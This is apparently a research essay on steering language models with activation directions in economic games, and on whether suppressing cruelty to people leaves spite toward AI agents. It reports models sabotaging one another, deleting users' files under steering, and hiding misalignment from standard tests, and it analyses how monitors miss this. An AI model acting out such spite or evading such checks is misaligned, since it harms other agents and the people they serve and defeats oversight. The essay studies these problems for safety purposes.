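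Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by telling Llama to answer with only a whole number. They calculated the average gift from the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens instead of asking a judge to rate the answer. This measures the choice directly, but the model doesn't explain it. Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini both to select the examples for the direction and to rate the steered answers, so the same bias could affect both stages.

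### Agreeable agents are easier to exploit

Both altruism studies used single decisions. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, studied repeated play, in which a model can retaliate. They steered Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, along the Big Five personality traits, a standard set in psychology that includes agreeableness and conscientiousness. To find the direction for each trait, they put one of two statements before the same neutral text, telling the model that its personality was either "100%" or "0%" that trait. They used the main axis along which the resulting activations differed as the direction.

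The model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years.

Agreeableness had the largest effects. The figures below are medians, and the opponents followed fixed rules.

| Behaviour | Without steering | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
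| Cooperates with an opponent that always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperates after an opponent returns to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliates after an opponent defects | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Against an opponent that always defects, a player that never cooperates serves three years per round. One that cooperates 44 per cent of the time serves 3.9 years on average, while its opponent serves less. The agreeable model was also more honest. When players could announce their moves, the unsteered model made a different move from the one it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Steering toward agreeableness reduced this to between 0 and 10 per cent, depending on the opponent.

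In the last set of games, both players were steered copies of the model. Two agreeable players together served 60 per cent fewer years than the baseline pair. A pair serves two years per round in total if both players cooperate and six if both defect. The baseline pair must therefore have served at least five years per round, with at least one player defecting in most rounds, and the agreeable pair must have cooperated nearly all the time. But agreeable players did badly for themselves when they faced other personalities.

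The baseline also makes the opposite test difficult. Without steering, the model's median behaviour was to retaliate every time and never forgive, so reducing agreeableness could not make these measures worse. As with Qwen's small gifts, a weak effect from subtracting a kind trait could mean that the model was already at the limit of what the game can measure.

Ong and colleagues' last experiment is one of the few in which a steered model's choices affected another language model. They did not compare human and AI opponents, so the experiment doesn't test how the model treats a victim it believes to be an AI.

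### Paying to make someone else lose

The dictator game can't distinguish spite from selfishness, because a selfish player and a spiteful one will both give zero, the smallest possible gift. If subtracting altruism had made Qwen actively hostile, its gifts alone would not have revealed this.

The responder's choice in the ultimatum game is more useful. Suppose the other player has $100 and offers $x$ of it. Rejecting the offer costs the responder $x$ and costs the proposer $100 - x$, so it changes the responder's utility by

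$$\Delta U = -x + s(100 - x)$$

where $s$ is the weight on the other player's loss. Rejecting an offer of $20, for instance, requires an $s$ above 0.25. As in other punishment games, this may reflect anger at an unfair offer and not a general wish for others to lose.

When Zhang and colleagues steered Llama towards generosity, it demanded a higher minimum offer, so it was more willing to give up money to deprive a stingy proposer of even more. A preference for equal shares fits the results better than a lower $s$ does. Such a preference would make a player both offer more and refuse to accept less, whereas a lower $s$ would make it accept worse offers. Subtracting the direction lowered the minimum offer Llama demanded, as we would expect from a player that cares only about its own payoff. Reversing altruism therefore made Llama less punitive in the one game where it could give up money to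 harm its counterpart.

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026), accepting a very low offer counts as altruistic, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' study it counts as selfish. Fan, Murugan and colleagues recorded Llama-3.3-70B's activations as it responded to offers of 10 to 100 tokens from "the proposer". They labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected offers "low altruism", then trained a linear probe (a simple classifier whose weights can serve as a steering direction) to tell the two apart.

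Both labels are defensible, since a selfish player and an altruistic player should each accept a low offer. Only a player that values fairness or the proposer's loss should reject it. The reverse of Fan and colleagues' direction might therefore be closer to a willingness to punish than to selfishness. The direction could also just represent the size of the offer, since the model was presumably more likely to accept large offers and a probe could do well by detecting size alone. The probe's 82 per cent accuracy on new trials from the preference games doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

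Fan and colleagues also steered with an altruism feature from a sparse autoencoder built by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire removed the 3.5 per cent of features it considered socially harmful before releasing the rest. This makes sense as a safety measure, but a researcher looking for a malice feature in the released set might find the most relevant ones missing.

### Anger and antisocial goals

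*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) comes closest to steering towards harmful behaviour in these settings, but it doesn't use a fixed direction. Its method trains small additions to the model's attention layers, which control how each token draws on information from other tokens. They are trained on preferred and less preferred responses for thousands of concepts, such as a writing style or a type of content. The target concept is part of the input, and the effect on the activations depends on the context. The results therefore show that a model can be steered towards an unfamiliar behavioural target, but not that a single malicious direction controls that behaviour.

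The method was tested on six models with SocialEval, a benchmark of 1,210 branching social scenarios in which the model chooses actions to try to reach a prosocial, self-interested or antisocial goal. In one of the two antisocial categories, the steered version scored higher than the benchmark's reference set-up for five of the six models. Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 75 to 100 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 87 to 76 per cent.

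The score measures success at reaching the goal, so a model can score higher by planning better or by becoming more willing to harm someone. Jafari and colleagues group the results by type of goal, not by whether the victim is a person or an AI. They also found that their method can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which might explain some of the gain on antisocial goals.

In the money games, they steered the models towards anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness rather than the antisocial targets, and checked whether each emotion shifted the models' choices in the same direction as people's. For anger, the agreement was clearest in the responder's role, where angry people reject more offers and four of the six models did too. Since a rejection costs both players money, this is some evidence that steering towards a hostile emotion can make a model harm its counterpart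 more often, even when it also loses money.

However, this is weak evidence. Each of the 15 combinations of emotion and role earned two points if the model's choices moved in the human direction, one if the change was ambiguous and none if they moved the other way. A model whose choices shifted up or down at random would score about 15 out of 30. The steered models scored between 15 and 22, and together they scored 107 out of 180, compared with 90 expected by chance. Matching the human pattern also doesn't always mean becoming more hostile. The benchmark has angry people giving *more* in the dictator game, so a model that became less generous when angry would lose points.

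### Altruism is not malice reversed

The directions in these studies differ most in what they contrast with kindness.

| Study | Trait | Opposite end of the contrast | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Zhang | Altruism | Self-interest | "Agent 2" |
| Sun and Zhang | Forgiveness | Caution and accountability | "Agent 2", sometimes with "Agent 3" |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generosity | Selfishness | "Another player" |
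| Ong and colleagues | Agreeableness | "0%" agreeableness | Fixed strategies or a steered copy |
| Fan and colleagues | Altruism | Rejecting an offer | "The proposer" |

Except perhaps for the "0%" personality, which might include hostility as well as coldness, none of the contrasts has cruelty at the other end. A small example shows why this matters. Let $h$ be concern for others and $m$ a wish to harm them, and suppose that they are directions of equal length at right angles. An altruistic answer contains $h$, and a selfish one contains neither. A kind answer also contains $h$, while a cruel one contains $m$. The two extraction methods then give

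$$d_{\text{altruism}} = h, \qquad d_{\text{malice}} = m - h$$

Subtracting the altruism direction removes concern for others but adds no wish to harm them. A model steered this way would exploit its counterpart for profit, but would not spend $5 just to make the counterpart lose $15. The altruism direction and the reverse of the malice direction would still look closely related by the usual standards, because the cosine between them is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

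If real models resemble this example, the altruism results are good evidence that $h$ affects choices in games but no direct evidence about $m$. They still make it more plausible that $m$ could carry over from conversation to games, because they show that at least one social trait does. However, the "generous" direction in Zhang and colleagues' results seems to include a demand for fairness that can make a model more punitive.

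The counterpart's identity remains a separate problem, since "Agent 2" could be a person or a program. Suppose that Qwen treats Agent 2 as an AI in a fraction $q$ of its responses and as a person in the rest, and that its unsteered gift is $15 in both cases. Steering raised the average gift by $40. The most it could have raised gifts to people is $85, from $15 to the full $100. If steering had no effect at all on gifts to AIs, an average increase of $40 would still be possible as long as

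$$85(1 - q) \geq 40$$

which holds whenever $q$ is below about 53 per cent. Even this large effect is therefore consistent with a direction that works only for human recipients, unless Qwen thought of Agent 2 as an AI more than half the time. Sun and Zhang plan to extend their work to games against language models and against people.

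## What experiment would settle the question?

No published study seems to have steered a model with a malicious direction and varied whether its victim was a person or an AI. Studies that steered models in games used traits milder than malice and mostly left the other player unidentified. Studies that varied whether the other player was labeled a person or an AI did not alter the model's activations. Most of what a combined experiment would need already exists, though, and one study of a different trait comes fairly close to that design.

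### The nearest existing test

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered models with a direction for pain. They built the direction by contrasting sentences about human pain, including grief and humiliation, with sentences about fear, bad news, painless sensations and neutral events. They then gave a steered model two buttons and told it to press one. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-32B chose a button that deleted something over a button that did nothing.

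| What the button deletes | No steering | Random directions | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's photos and poems | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Another model's weights | 0% | 21% | 10% | 44% | 58% |
| The model's own weights | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |

This initially looks like shared control, because a direction built from sentences about people made the model harm a person, another model and itself. Losing some photos is a different harm from losing every copy of a model's weights, so we can't tell from the gap between 75 and 58 per cent whether the model favours people or AIs.

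It's also doubtful that the steered model wanted to harm anyone. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the unsteered model always gave opposite answers. The steered model gave the harmful button as its answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts. Steering seems to have drawn it to the harmful option whichever question they asked, and they don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm. They had also fine-tuned the model to stop it from denying that it had internal states, so the exact rates may not hold for the released version.

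### Matched scenarios and a costly choice

A direct test needs two directions, one derived from cruelty to people and one from cruelty to AIs. The scenarios behind them should differ only in whether the victim is a person or an AI. For example, a person or an AI makes a mistake in a shared task and asks what the model thinks of the work. In either case, a cruel answer can mock the work and give advice that will ruin the next attempt. The test would have to exclude scenarios about injury or bereavement, which have no equivalent for an AI. The cruel and kind answers in each pair concern the same victim, so subtracting the activations for the kind answer from those for the cruel one removes most of the effect of the victim's label and keeps the difference in treatment.

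The scoring rubric also needs rewriting, because "evil" is usually described as harming people, even in recent work such as *SYNC* (2026). A neutral phrase such as "harm to the counterpart" would help. People should still check a sample from both sets, because Li and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.6 between their judge's evil scores and human ratings of 200 responses. Researchers should also keep a scenario only if both its human and AI versions pass the filter, since otherwise the two directions would come from different situations.

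Both directions might also capture a rude tone. Nadaf also extracted style directions, such as formal against casual, and these overlapped across subjects by 80 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the persona directions. A large overlap between the human-victim and AI-victim directions could therefore come from tone alone. A third direction, built from blunt and polite answers that are equally well meant, would show whether tone by itself changes what the model does.

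To measure the outcome, researchers could adapt a prompt that Li and Shirado used to study punishment. Both players start with 100 points, and the model can give up 6 of its own to remove 30 from its counterpart. In the original, the counterpart has just refused to share. If researchers removed that phase, the counterpart would have done nothing wrong, and giving up the points would make sense only for a player with $s$ above 0.2, as in the earlier destruction game, or for one whose goal is to finish ahead. A second offer to destroy points after the model has taken the lead would help distinguish these two explanations.

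The prompt should describe the counterpart as either "a person" or "an AI agent". It should say that there are no further rounds, that the counterpart won't learn who made the choice, and what the points are for. If points are converted to money for a person but are worth nothing to an AI, the two victims lose different things. If an AI's points go to its owner, the real victim is a person. Points that count only towards each player's own score avoid both problems, although they make the harm rather mild.

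*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* had each human participant make 13 decisions and carried out one of them, chosen at random. For a model, it would be better to start a new conversation for each decision, because a model that sees both victims in one conversation might simply match its second decision to its first.

The model then plays against each kind of counterpart without steering, with the human-victim direction, and with the AI-victim direction.

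### An invented result

In an invented set of results, the unsteered model destroys a human's points in 5 per cent of trials and an AI's points in 10 per cent. Steering with the human-victim direction raises the rates to 45 per cent for humans and 18 per cent for AIs. The increase is 40 percentage points for humans and 8 for AIs, a difference of 32.

If each of these four rates, $p_1$ to $p_4$, comes from $n$ independent trials, the standard error of the difference is

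$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}$$

With $n = 400$, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 25 to 39.

In practice the trials wouldn't be independent, because researchers usually run each scenario many times. Ten runs of one scenario provide much more evidence about that scenario than about scenarios in general. The exact wording of a prompt can also change the results a great deal. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of standard test questions, the evil scores of four badly trained models spread over an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. For this reason, Nadaf treats each prompt, rather than each answer, as the unit of evidence.

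If each scenario has $m$ runs and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is $\rho$, the variance of each rate grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Suppose the 400 trials are 10 runs of 40 scenarios and $\rho$ is 0.3. The factor is 3.7, and the interval widens from 7 points either side to about 14. With 4 runs of 100 scenarios, it would be about 10 points either side. Tagliabue and colleagues used almost the same arrangement, with 101 scenarios and 404 choices for each condition. Using the same scenarios for both victims can narrow the interval again, because a scenario that provokes destruction whoever the victim is has less effect on the difference.

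The unequal starting rates also need checking. In this invented example, the log-odds of harm rise by 2.7 when the target is human and by 0.7 when it is an AI. The same increase for AIs as for humans would have raised the rate of harm against AIs from 10 to 63 per cent, so the starting rates don't explain the gap.

### What the AI-victim direction adds

The invented result counts against shared control in its simplest form, but it fits both separate and gated control. Steering with the human-victim direction might have little effect on harm to AIs because another direction governs that harm, or because the model responds weakly to any malicious direction when its counterpart is an AI. Steering with the AI-victim direction would distinguish these explanations. The table gives the destruction rates each hypothesis predicts, using the same invented starting rates and the same two effect sizes.

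| Hypothesis | Human-victim direction, against a human | Human-victim direction, against an AI | AI-victim direction, against a human | AI-victim direction, against an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 45% | 63% | 45% | 63% |
| Separate control | 45% | 18% | 9% | 63% |
| Gated control | 45% | 18% | 45% | 18% |

Real results would probably be less clear-cut. If the AI-victim direction raised the rate of destruction to 63 per cent against AIs and 25 per cent against humans, the most likely explanation would be that the AI-victim and human-victim directions share a component and each also has a component specific to its victim.

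The AI-victim direction might also have no effect on how the model treats anyone. This would be hard to interpret, because the model might have no such direction or the extraction might have failed. Before using the direction in the game, researchers should therefore check that it makes the model crueller to AIs in conversations that weren't used to extract it. If it passes that check but doesn't lead the model to destroy an AI's points, the direction may control how the model talks to AIs but not what it does to them, much as Sun and Zhang found for forgiveness.

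Steering would bypass any early gate that keeps the malicious direction from activating towards AIs, so researchers also need to compare projections in the unsteered model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a suitable method, which is to write system prompts that encourage a trait to different degrees and measure how strongly each one activates the corresponding direction. Here the prompts would tell the model to show different degrees of cruelty to a person or to an AI. If the model becomes cruel to AIs while its projection onto the human-victim direction stays flat, something other than that direction is producing the cruelty. If neither the cruelty nor the projection rises for AIs, an early gate is more likely.

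### Controls

Steering a model strongly in any direction can disturb its choices, so researchers need to compare each malicious direction with random directions of the same length. Ten random directions may be too few. Tagliabue and colleagues first compared the pain direction with ten random directions pooled, then with 100 individual ones. When a button only deleted the user's photos, at most 5 of the 100 matched the effect of the pain direction. But across five harmful buttons that were also described as relieving the model's pain, 22 of the 100 led to at least as much harm as the pain direction.

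The experiment should test the random directions on both human and AI victims, because in the button task they led the model to delete another model's weights more often than the user's photos. If they also raised destruction of an AI's points from 10 to 18 per cent in the invented example, the human-victim direction would have no specific effect on AIs.

Each direction also needs a check on its reliability. Researchers can split the scenarios in half at random, extract a direction from each half, and measure the cosine between the two. Call this cosine $r_H$ for the human-victim direction and $r_A$ for the AI-victim one. If the disagreement between halves is only noise, the cosine between the underlying directions is roughly

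$$\cos_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_H\, r_A}}$$

where the observed cosine also comes from half-sets. With an observed cosine of 0.4, $r_H = 0.8$ and $r_A = 0.5$, the estimate is 0.63. The less reliable direction would also be weaker in the game, because more of each push would go into noise. A badly measured AI-victim direction could then produce the weak effects that gated control predicts.

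Both directions should also use the same kind of baseline. The cosine between Tagliabue and colleagues' pain and fear directions was 0.12 when they subtracted all the control sentences, which included fear, from the pain sentences, and 0.58 when they built both directions against neutral sentences.

Researchers should choose the steering strength on separate scenarios and report results at several strengths. In the button task, half the usual strength left most of the model's choices close to normal. At one and a half times the usual strength, its choices depended mainly on the order of the buttons. The rate of choosing to delete the photos fell from 95 to 40 per cent when the delete button came first, and rose to 71 per cent when it came second. Every game should therefore appear equally often with the destructive option first and second.

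A coherence score helps find where the model breaks down, but it doesn't show whether the model understands the game. Sun and Zhang's instructions to their coherence judge allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100. Asking the steered model how many points each player would have after each option is a better test of understanding. When steered towards pain, Qwen 2.5-32B still answered 99.6 per cent of simple two-option questions correctly, but the 72-billion-parameter version answered only 76.5 per cent correctly. Without steering, both got everything right. Some of the larger model's harmful choices could therefore be mistakes.

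A model can interpret the payoffs correctly and still pick whichever option sounds worst. To detect this, researchers could sometimes ask the model which option to *block*. A spiteful model would block the harmless one. If the model picks the destructive option both when asked what to choose and when asked what to block, it is reacting to the words. Other versions of the game could let the model destroy points that belong to nobody, or give up 6 points so that its counterpart gains 30. These would show whether steering makes it destroy points or give them up indiscriminately.

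How often a model chooses destruction can also depend on the alternative. In the table of button choices, steering towards sadness made the model delete the photos 59 per cent of the time when the other button did nothing, but only 10 per cent when that button turned on a lamp. With the lamp as the alternative, steering towards pain still made it delete them 83 per cent of the time. A game that offers only "destroy" and "do nothing" could therefore make a direction look more malicious than it is.

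The experiment should count refusals to play a malicious character separately from choices to spare the victim. Otherwise, a direction that only weakened refusals would look like one that created malice. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gemma-3-27B refused to play a sadistic character, then played it enthusiastically after slight steering.

The labels raise two further problems. The model may not believe them, and "a person" is probably less convincing than "an AI agent" in an automated game. Suppose the steered model destroys 45 per cent of the time when it believes its counterpart is human and 18 per cent when it believes it is an AI, but believes the human label in only 60 per cent of trials. The observed rate against supposed humans would be

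$$0.6 \times 45 + 0.4 \times 18 \approx 34 \text{ per cent}$$

If the model doesn't believe its counterpart is who it's said to be, a real difference will look smaller, but a false one won't appear. To check for this, researchers could ask the model afterwards who it thought its counterpart was, or train a classifier on its activations in conversations where the counterpart's identity is clear.

The label could also affect more than the model's view of the victim. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a direction for Qwen3.6-27B that contrasts automated grading with grading by a human. Steering with it changed the model's violent actions, falsehoods and cheating on tasks, although neither kind of grader was a victim. A comment on the post speculates that Qwen may associate the word "human" with good behaviour in general. Researchers could easily test this here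 by keeping the victim fixed and changing whether a person or an AI runs the game. If this alone changes the rate of destruction, the label's effect doesn't depend only on how the model sees the victim.

Finally, the model may recognise the game as a test, since economists have studied similar games for decades. Cassel and colleagues found that models mentioned being tested in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts, but expect that unspoken awareness may still affect behaviour. Steering could also make a model more harmful by making it less likely to notice the test. Repeating the experiment inside an ordinary task, such as sharing a computing cluster, would show whether the result depends on the game being obviously artificial.

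### The removal test

Adding a direction shows what behavior it can cause, but not whether the behavior depends on it when nothing is added. An experiment could test this by ablating the human-victim direction in a model that is already cruel to AIs and checking whether the cruelty persists.

Researchers would need to train one model on examples of cruelty to AI agents and a second on matched examples of cruelty to people. They should extract the persona directions from the original model, before this training. The training is needed because an ordinary model has too little cruelty to remove. Tagliabue and colleagues had the same problem when they ablated the pain direction. Nothing changed in 24 of 25 models, but those models hadn't shown distress in the first place. Negative steering may have had weak effects in the altruism studies for a similar reason.

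Suppose the first model destroys an AI's points in 60 per cent of trials. These results are also invented:

| What researchers remove | If control is separate | If control is shared or gated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| A random direction | 58% | 58% |
| The human-victim direction | 55% | 15% |
| The AI-victim direction | 15% | 15% |

The test can't distinguish shared from gated control, because both involve only one malicious direction to remove. Steering is needed to tell them apart.

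Cruelty to AI agents that persists after the ablation supports separate control only if the ablation worked. The same ablation should stop the second model's cruelty to people, and the projection onto the removed direction should fall to zero. When Tagliabue and colleagues changed the weights so that the model could no longer write along one pain direction, the projection reached zero at every layer. Some of their attempts to remove the direction while the model was running lowered the projection by only about 40 per cent.

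Even completely removing a direction can leave the behaviour in place for other reasons. Nadaf tried three ways of editing misalignment out of a model's weights after training, and all failed. In the clearest case, about 97 per cent of the structure re-formed inside the subspace the edit had cleared. Cruelty could also increase, just as misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent when Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from their medical model. If removing the human-victim direction made a model crueller to AIs, the two would clearly be connected, but the result would not fit any of the three hypotheses.

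Researchers could also compare the two trained models' attention heads, the separate units in a model's attention layers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* traced misalignment directions to individual heads in several fine-tuned models, and three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all of them. If the model trained to be cruel to AIs and the one trained to be cruel to people relied on the same heads, that would be evidence for shared or gated control, but the overlap could again reflect content or style.

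The training itself might create the mechanism that the test then finds. If the examples show cruelty to AIs alongside kindness to people, they teach the model to distinguish between the two. If they show only cruelty to AIs, the cruelty may spread to people, which would be some evidence for shared control. Researchers should train both versions and also test the original model with an instruction to be cruel to AIs, because prompting and training can work differently. Li and colleagues found an average rank correlation of −0.75 between evil answers and distance from the training data in models trained on insecure code, but only −0.08 when they told the same base models to be evil. If removing the human-victim direction stops prompted cruelty to AIs but not trained cruelty, the trained model has probably learned a separate mechanism for the same behaviour.

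## What would remain if only cruelty to people were steered away?

A developer could run something like the removal test without considering AI victims. The developer would extract a direction from cruel and kind answers to people, subtract it whenever the model runs, check that the model no longer treats people cruelly, and release it. The model might still act spitefully towards other AIs.

Spite towards AIs that remains after steering is a serious safety problem only if four premises hold: spite makes agents more likely to accept conflicts that hurt both sides, some important future conflicts will be between AI systems, developers test their interventions mainly on harm to people, and a model can pass those tests while still being spiteful towards AIs.

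### How spite leads to conflict

War puzzles economists because fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided between them. *A Preference for War* (Trager, 2024) summarises Fearon's 1995 result that, as long as neither side likes risk for its own sake, there is always a peaceful settlement both prefer to war.

Suppose two agents are in dispute over 100 points, and each expects to end up with 40 if they fight. A selfish agent accepts any settlement that gives it at least 40, so both accept any split between 40–60 and 60–40. Now suppose one agent has spite $s$. Fighting is worth $40 - 40s$ to it, and a share of $x$ is worth $x - s(100 - x)$, so it settles only if

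$$x \geq \frac{40 + 60s}{1 + s}$$

With $s = 0.5$, its minimum is about 47. The range of possible settlements shrinks from 20 points to about 13, but it never disappears at any $s$ as long as the other agent is selfish. If both agents have the same $s$, the range disappears once $s$ exceeds 1. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, call a conflict costly if there is another outcome that every agent involved would prefer. When two agents both have $s$ above 1, there is no peaceful division of the points that both would prefer to fighting, however much the fighting harms everyone else.

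Milder spite matters when agents are unsure of each other. Macé and colleagues argue that agents risk conflict because they don't know how the other side will bargain, and that spite makes losing resources in a fight less painful and winning more attractive. Suppose the agent in the example makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and its counterpart has committed to conceding no more than some limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 70. A selfish agent does best by demanding 55, which leads to a fight 25 per cent of the time. An agent with $s = 0.5$ does best by demanding about 58, which raises the chance of a fight to 42 per cent. On average, the higher demand leaves the spiteful agent 0.6 points worse off and its counterpart 2.8 points worse off.

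Macé and colleagues point out that spite does not by definition raise the expected costs of conflict, and a counterpart that recognises a spiteful agent might concede more to avoid a fight. In the model in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017), irrational toughness wins better bargains but also causes more wasteful conflict. Spite can also be aimed at a particular enemy. In Lehmann's model in *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war*, voters' wish to punish an enemy can lead a country into war even when buying the enemy off would be ten times cheaper.

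### Why the counterpart might be an AI

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) predicts that agents with separate goals will clash over scarce resources, such as appointment slots or chances to bid. The Claude copies that sabotaged one another over the server software had already clashed this way on a small scale. These clashes come from self-interest, but they would give a spiteful agent opportunities to do harm.

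Spite towards AIs could also hurt people. If an AI acts for a group of people and wants them to do well, a model that is spiteful towards that AI could frustrate its preferences by harming those people, even if the model isn't hostile to any human.

Training could plausibly produce spite specifically towards AIs. Macé and colleagues describe four ways spite might arise, two of which involve training agents against one another. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can succeed by lowering its rivals' scores, so the process may favour a wish to harm them. Spite can also commit an agent to fighting even at a loss, and rivals that know this may give way.

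A model could also pick up spite from people, for instance by imitating demonstrators who retaliate when they gain nothing from it. A useful habit could also generalise badly. Suppose agents learn to cooperate under the threat of permanent punishment. If they all cooperate, none of them carries out the threat during training, so nothing corrects a punishment that is far too harsh.

Spite learned by competing with other AIs might have little to do with the cruel characters in a model's training text, so a direction extracted from those characters could miss it. Spite copied from people seems more likely to share a direction with cruelty to people. No experiment seems to have compared these two kinds of spite.

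### Passing the test while the behaviour persists

The premise about testing is the easiest to support, because the usual definition of "evil" and the main tests for emergent misalignment concern people and society. Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) also warn in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* that ethical evaluations of isolated models may not carry over to groups of agents. Some work, such as that on apparent welfare regard, does test how models behave towards AIs, but it doesn't check whether an intervention has removed malice.

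*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can pass a misalignment test while bad behaviour persists. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison only if the dish contained fish. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of answers were misaligned.

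They found larger effects when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25 per cent when a system prompt asked for each answer as a Python string.

Training data that showed kindness to people and cruelty to AIs would have the same structure as the recipes, with the victim in place of the fish. A model trained on it might pass every test with a human victim. However, Dubiński and colleagues varied the context, not the victim. They also tested only interventions that changed training. Subtracting a direction affects every prompt, including ones nobody thought to test, so it could succeed where those interventions failed.

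### Monitoring failures and steering failures

Monitoring and steering can each fail without the other failing. Monitoring fails if the model's projection onto the human-victim direction stays low while the model is spiteful towards AIs. Steering fails if the developer subtracts that direction and the projection falls, but the model still harms AIs.

In the earlier example, cruelty to a person is $g + u$ and cruelty to an AI is $g + w$. Subtracting the human-victim direction, $g + u$, once from $g + w$ leaves $w - u$. This removes the shared part, $g$, but not the part specific to AIs, $w$.

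| Length of each part | Score when cruel to a person | Score when cruel to an AI | Harm to AIs after steering, if $g$ causes it | Harm to AIs after steering, if $w$ causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ is 1, $u$ and $w$ are 2 | 5 | 1 | Stops | Continues |
| $g$ is 2, $u$ and $w$ are 1 | 5 | 4 | Stops | Continues |

The monitor misses cruelty to AIs when $g$ is short and catches it when $g$ is long, whether or not steering can stop it. Its detections and misses therefore don't show a developer whether steering will work.

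Gated control can also cause steering to fail. Suppose a model harms people 30 per cent of the time and AIs equally often, with a projection of 5 in both cases. If the direction acts at full strength on harm to people but at a fifth of that strength on harm to AIs, lowering the projection to zero reduces harm to people to 0.3 per cent but harm to AIs only to 14 per cent.

Sun and Zhang provide some evidence on both kinds of failure, though for gentler traits. When they prompted Qwen to be altruistic in games, its projection onto the altruism direction rose, so a direction built from conversation can at least work as a monitor in a game. Their forgiveness results resemble a steering failure, because the model's choices did not match its words.

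Monitoring can fail even earlier, if a developer tries to extract a direction for cruelty to AIs, gets nothing usable, and concludes that the model has none. The borrowed evil direction that Zeng and colleagues used on gpt-oss-20b shows why that conclusion would be a mistake.

Steering also makes the monitor less informative. Once a developer subtracts a direction, a low projection onto it may show only that the subtraction worked. The developer then needs evidence from the model's behaviour.

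### Misalignment that spreads between agents

A model that starts out harmless might also change through contact with other AIs. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, a May 2026 paper by IBM researchers, tested this in more than 3,500 three-player games. The games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken (where the worst outcome comes when neither side backs down) and the stag hunt (where cooperation pays best, but only if the others cooperate too). Each game had five rounds, and players exchanged short messages before each decision.

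In some games, all three players had a default prompt that described them as competitive game players. In others, one player had the default prompt, a benevolent player was also told to value honesty and others' wellbeing, and a malicious one was told to win by any means, lying if necessary. The malicious prompt is an instruction to win ruthlessly, which is different from an instruction to be spiteful.

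Before and after each game, the researchers gave the default player yes-or-no questionnaires on 12 traits. The table shows how its psychopathy score changed, in percentage points. The last two columns show results from games in which the researchers repeated the default prompt every turn, either alone or with the remedy described below.

| Model | Three default players | Mixed players | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, with the remedy |
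|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +17 | +35 | +46 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +9 | +16 | +30 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1 | +1 | +11 | −13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial after playing, even when no player had a malicious prompt, so competition by itself explains some of the change. They changed more when there was a malicious player in the game. Qwen and gpt-oss mostly did not become more antisocial, so contagion isn't a general property of language models.

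Repeating the prompt often made things worse. The researchers suggest that a system prompt leaves out much of what makes a model cooperative. Another, simpler reason may be that the repeated prompt told the model to be competitive.

Their remedy, "steering with implicit traits", uses prompting, not activation steering. Before the game, they identified traits for which the model agreed with at least 85 per cent of the questionnaire's statements. During the game, they added some of those statements, such as one about treating other people with kindness and respect, to the repeated prompt. This did better than repetition alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. Some antisocial changes remained, and Llama's agreement that the ends justify the means still rose by 20 points.

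Statements about people helped after games against other models, but the evidence for transfer is weak. The prompts called the opponents "Player 1" and "Player 2" without saying what they were. The added statements came from the same collection as the questionnaire, so the model's answers may partly have echoed them. The scores measure the models' self-reports, not how much harm they did to one another. The method doesn't examine activations, so it can't show which direction, if any, was responsible.

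### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to extract a direction from examples with several kinds of victim. With equal numbers of human and AI victims, the average direction would be $g + u/2 + w/2$. Subtracting it once from cruelty to an AI leaves half of $w$. Subtracting it twice removes $w$ but makes the $g$ and $u$ components negative, which might have side effects. Mixed examples therefore improve monitoring more reliably than steering.

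A developer could instead subtract a separate AI-victim direction. This avoids the averaging problem, but directions with different names may control the same behavior. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) trained five directions for separate traits, including persistence and caution about risk. All five mainly made the model act more autonomously and defer less. If malice works like this, steering against cruelty to people might already reduce cruelty to AIs, and an AI-victim direction might add little.

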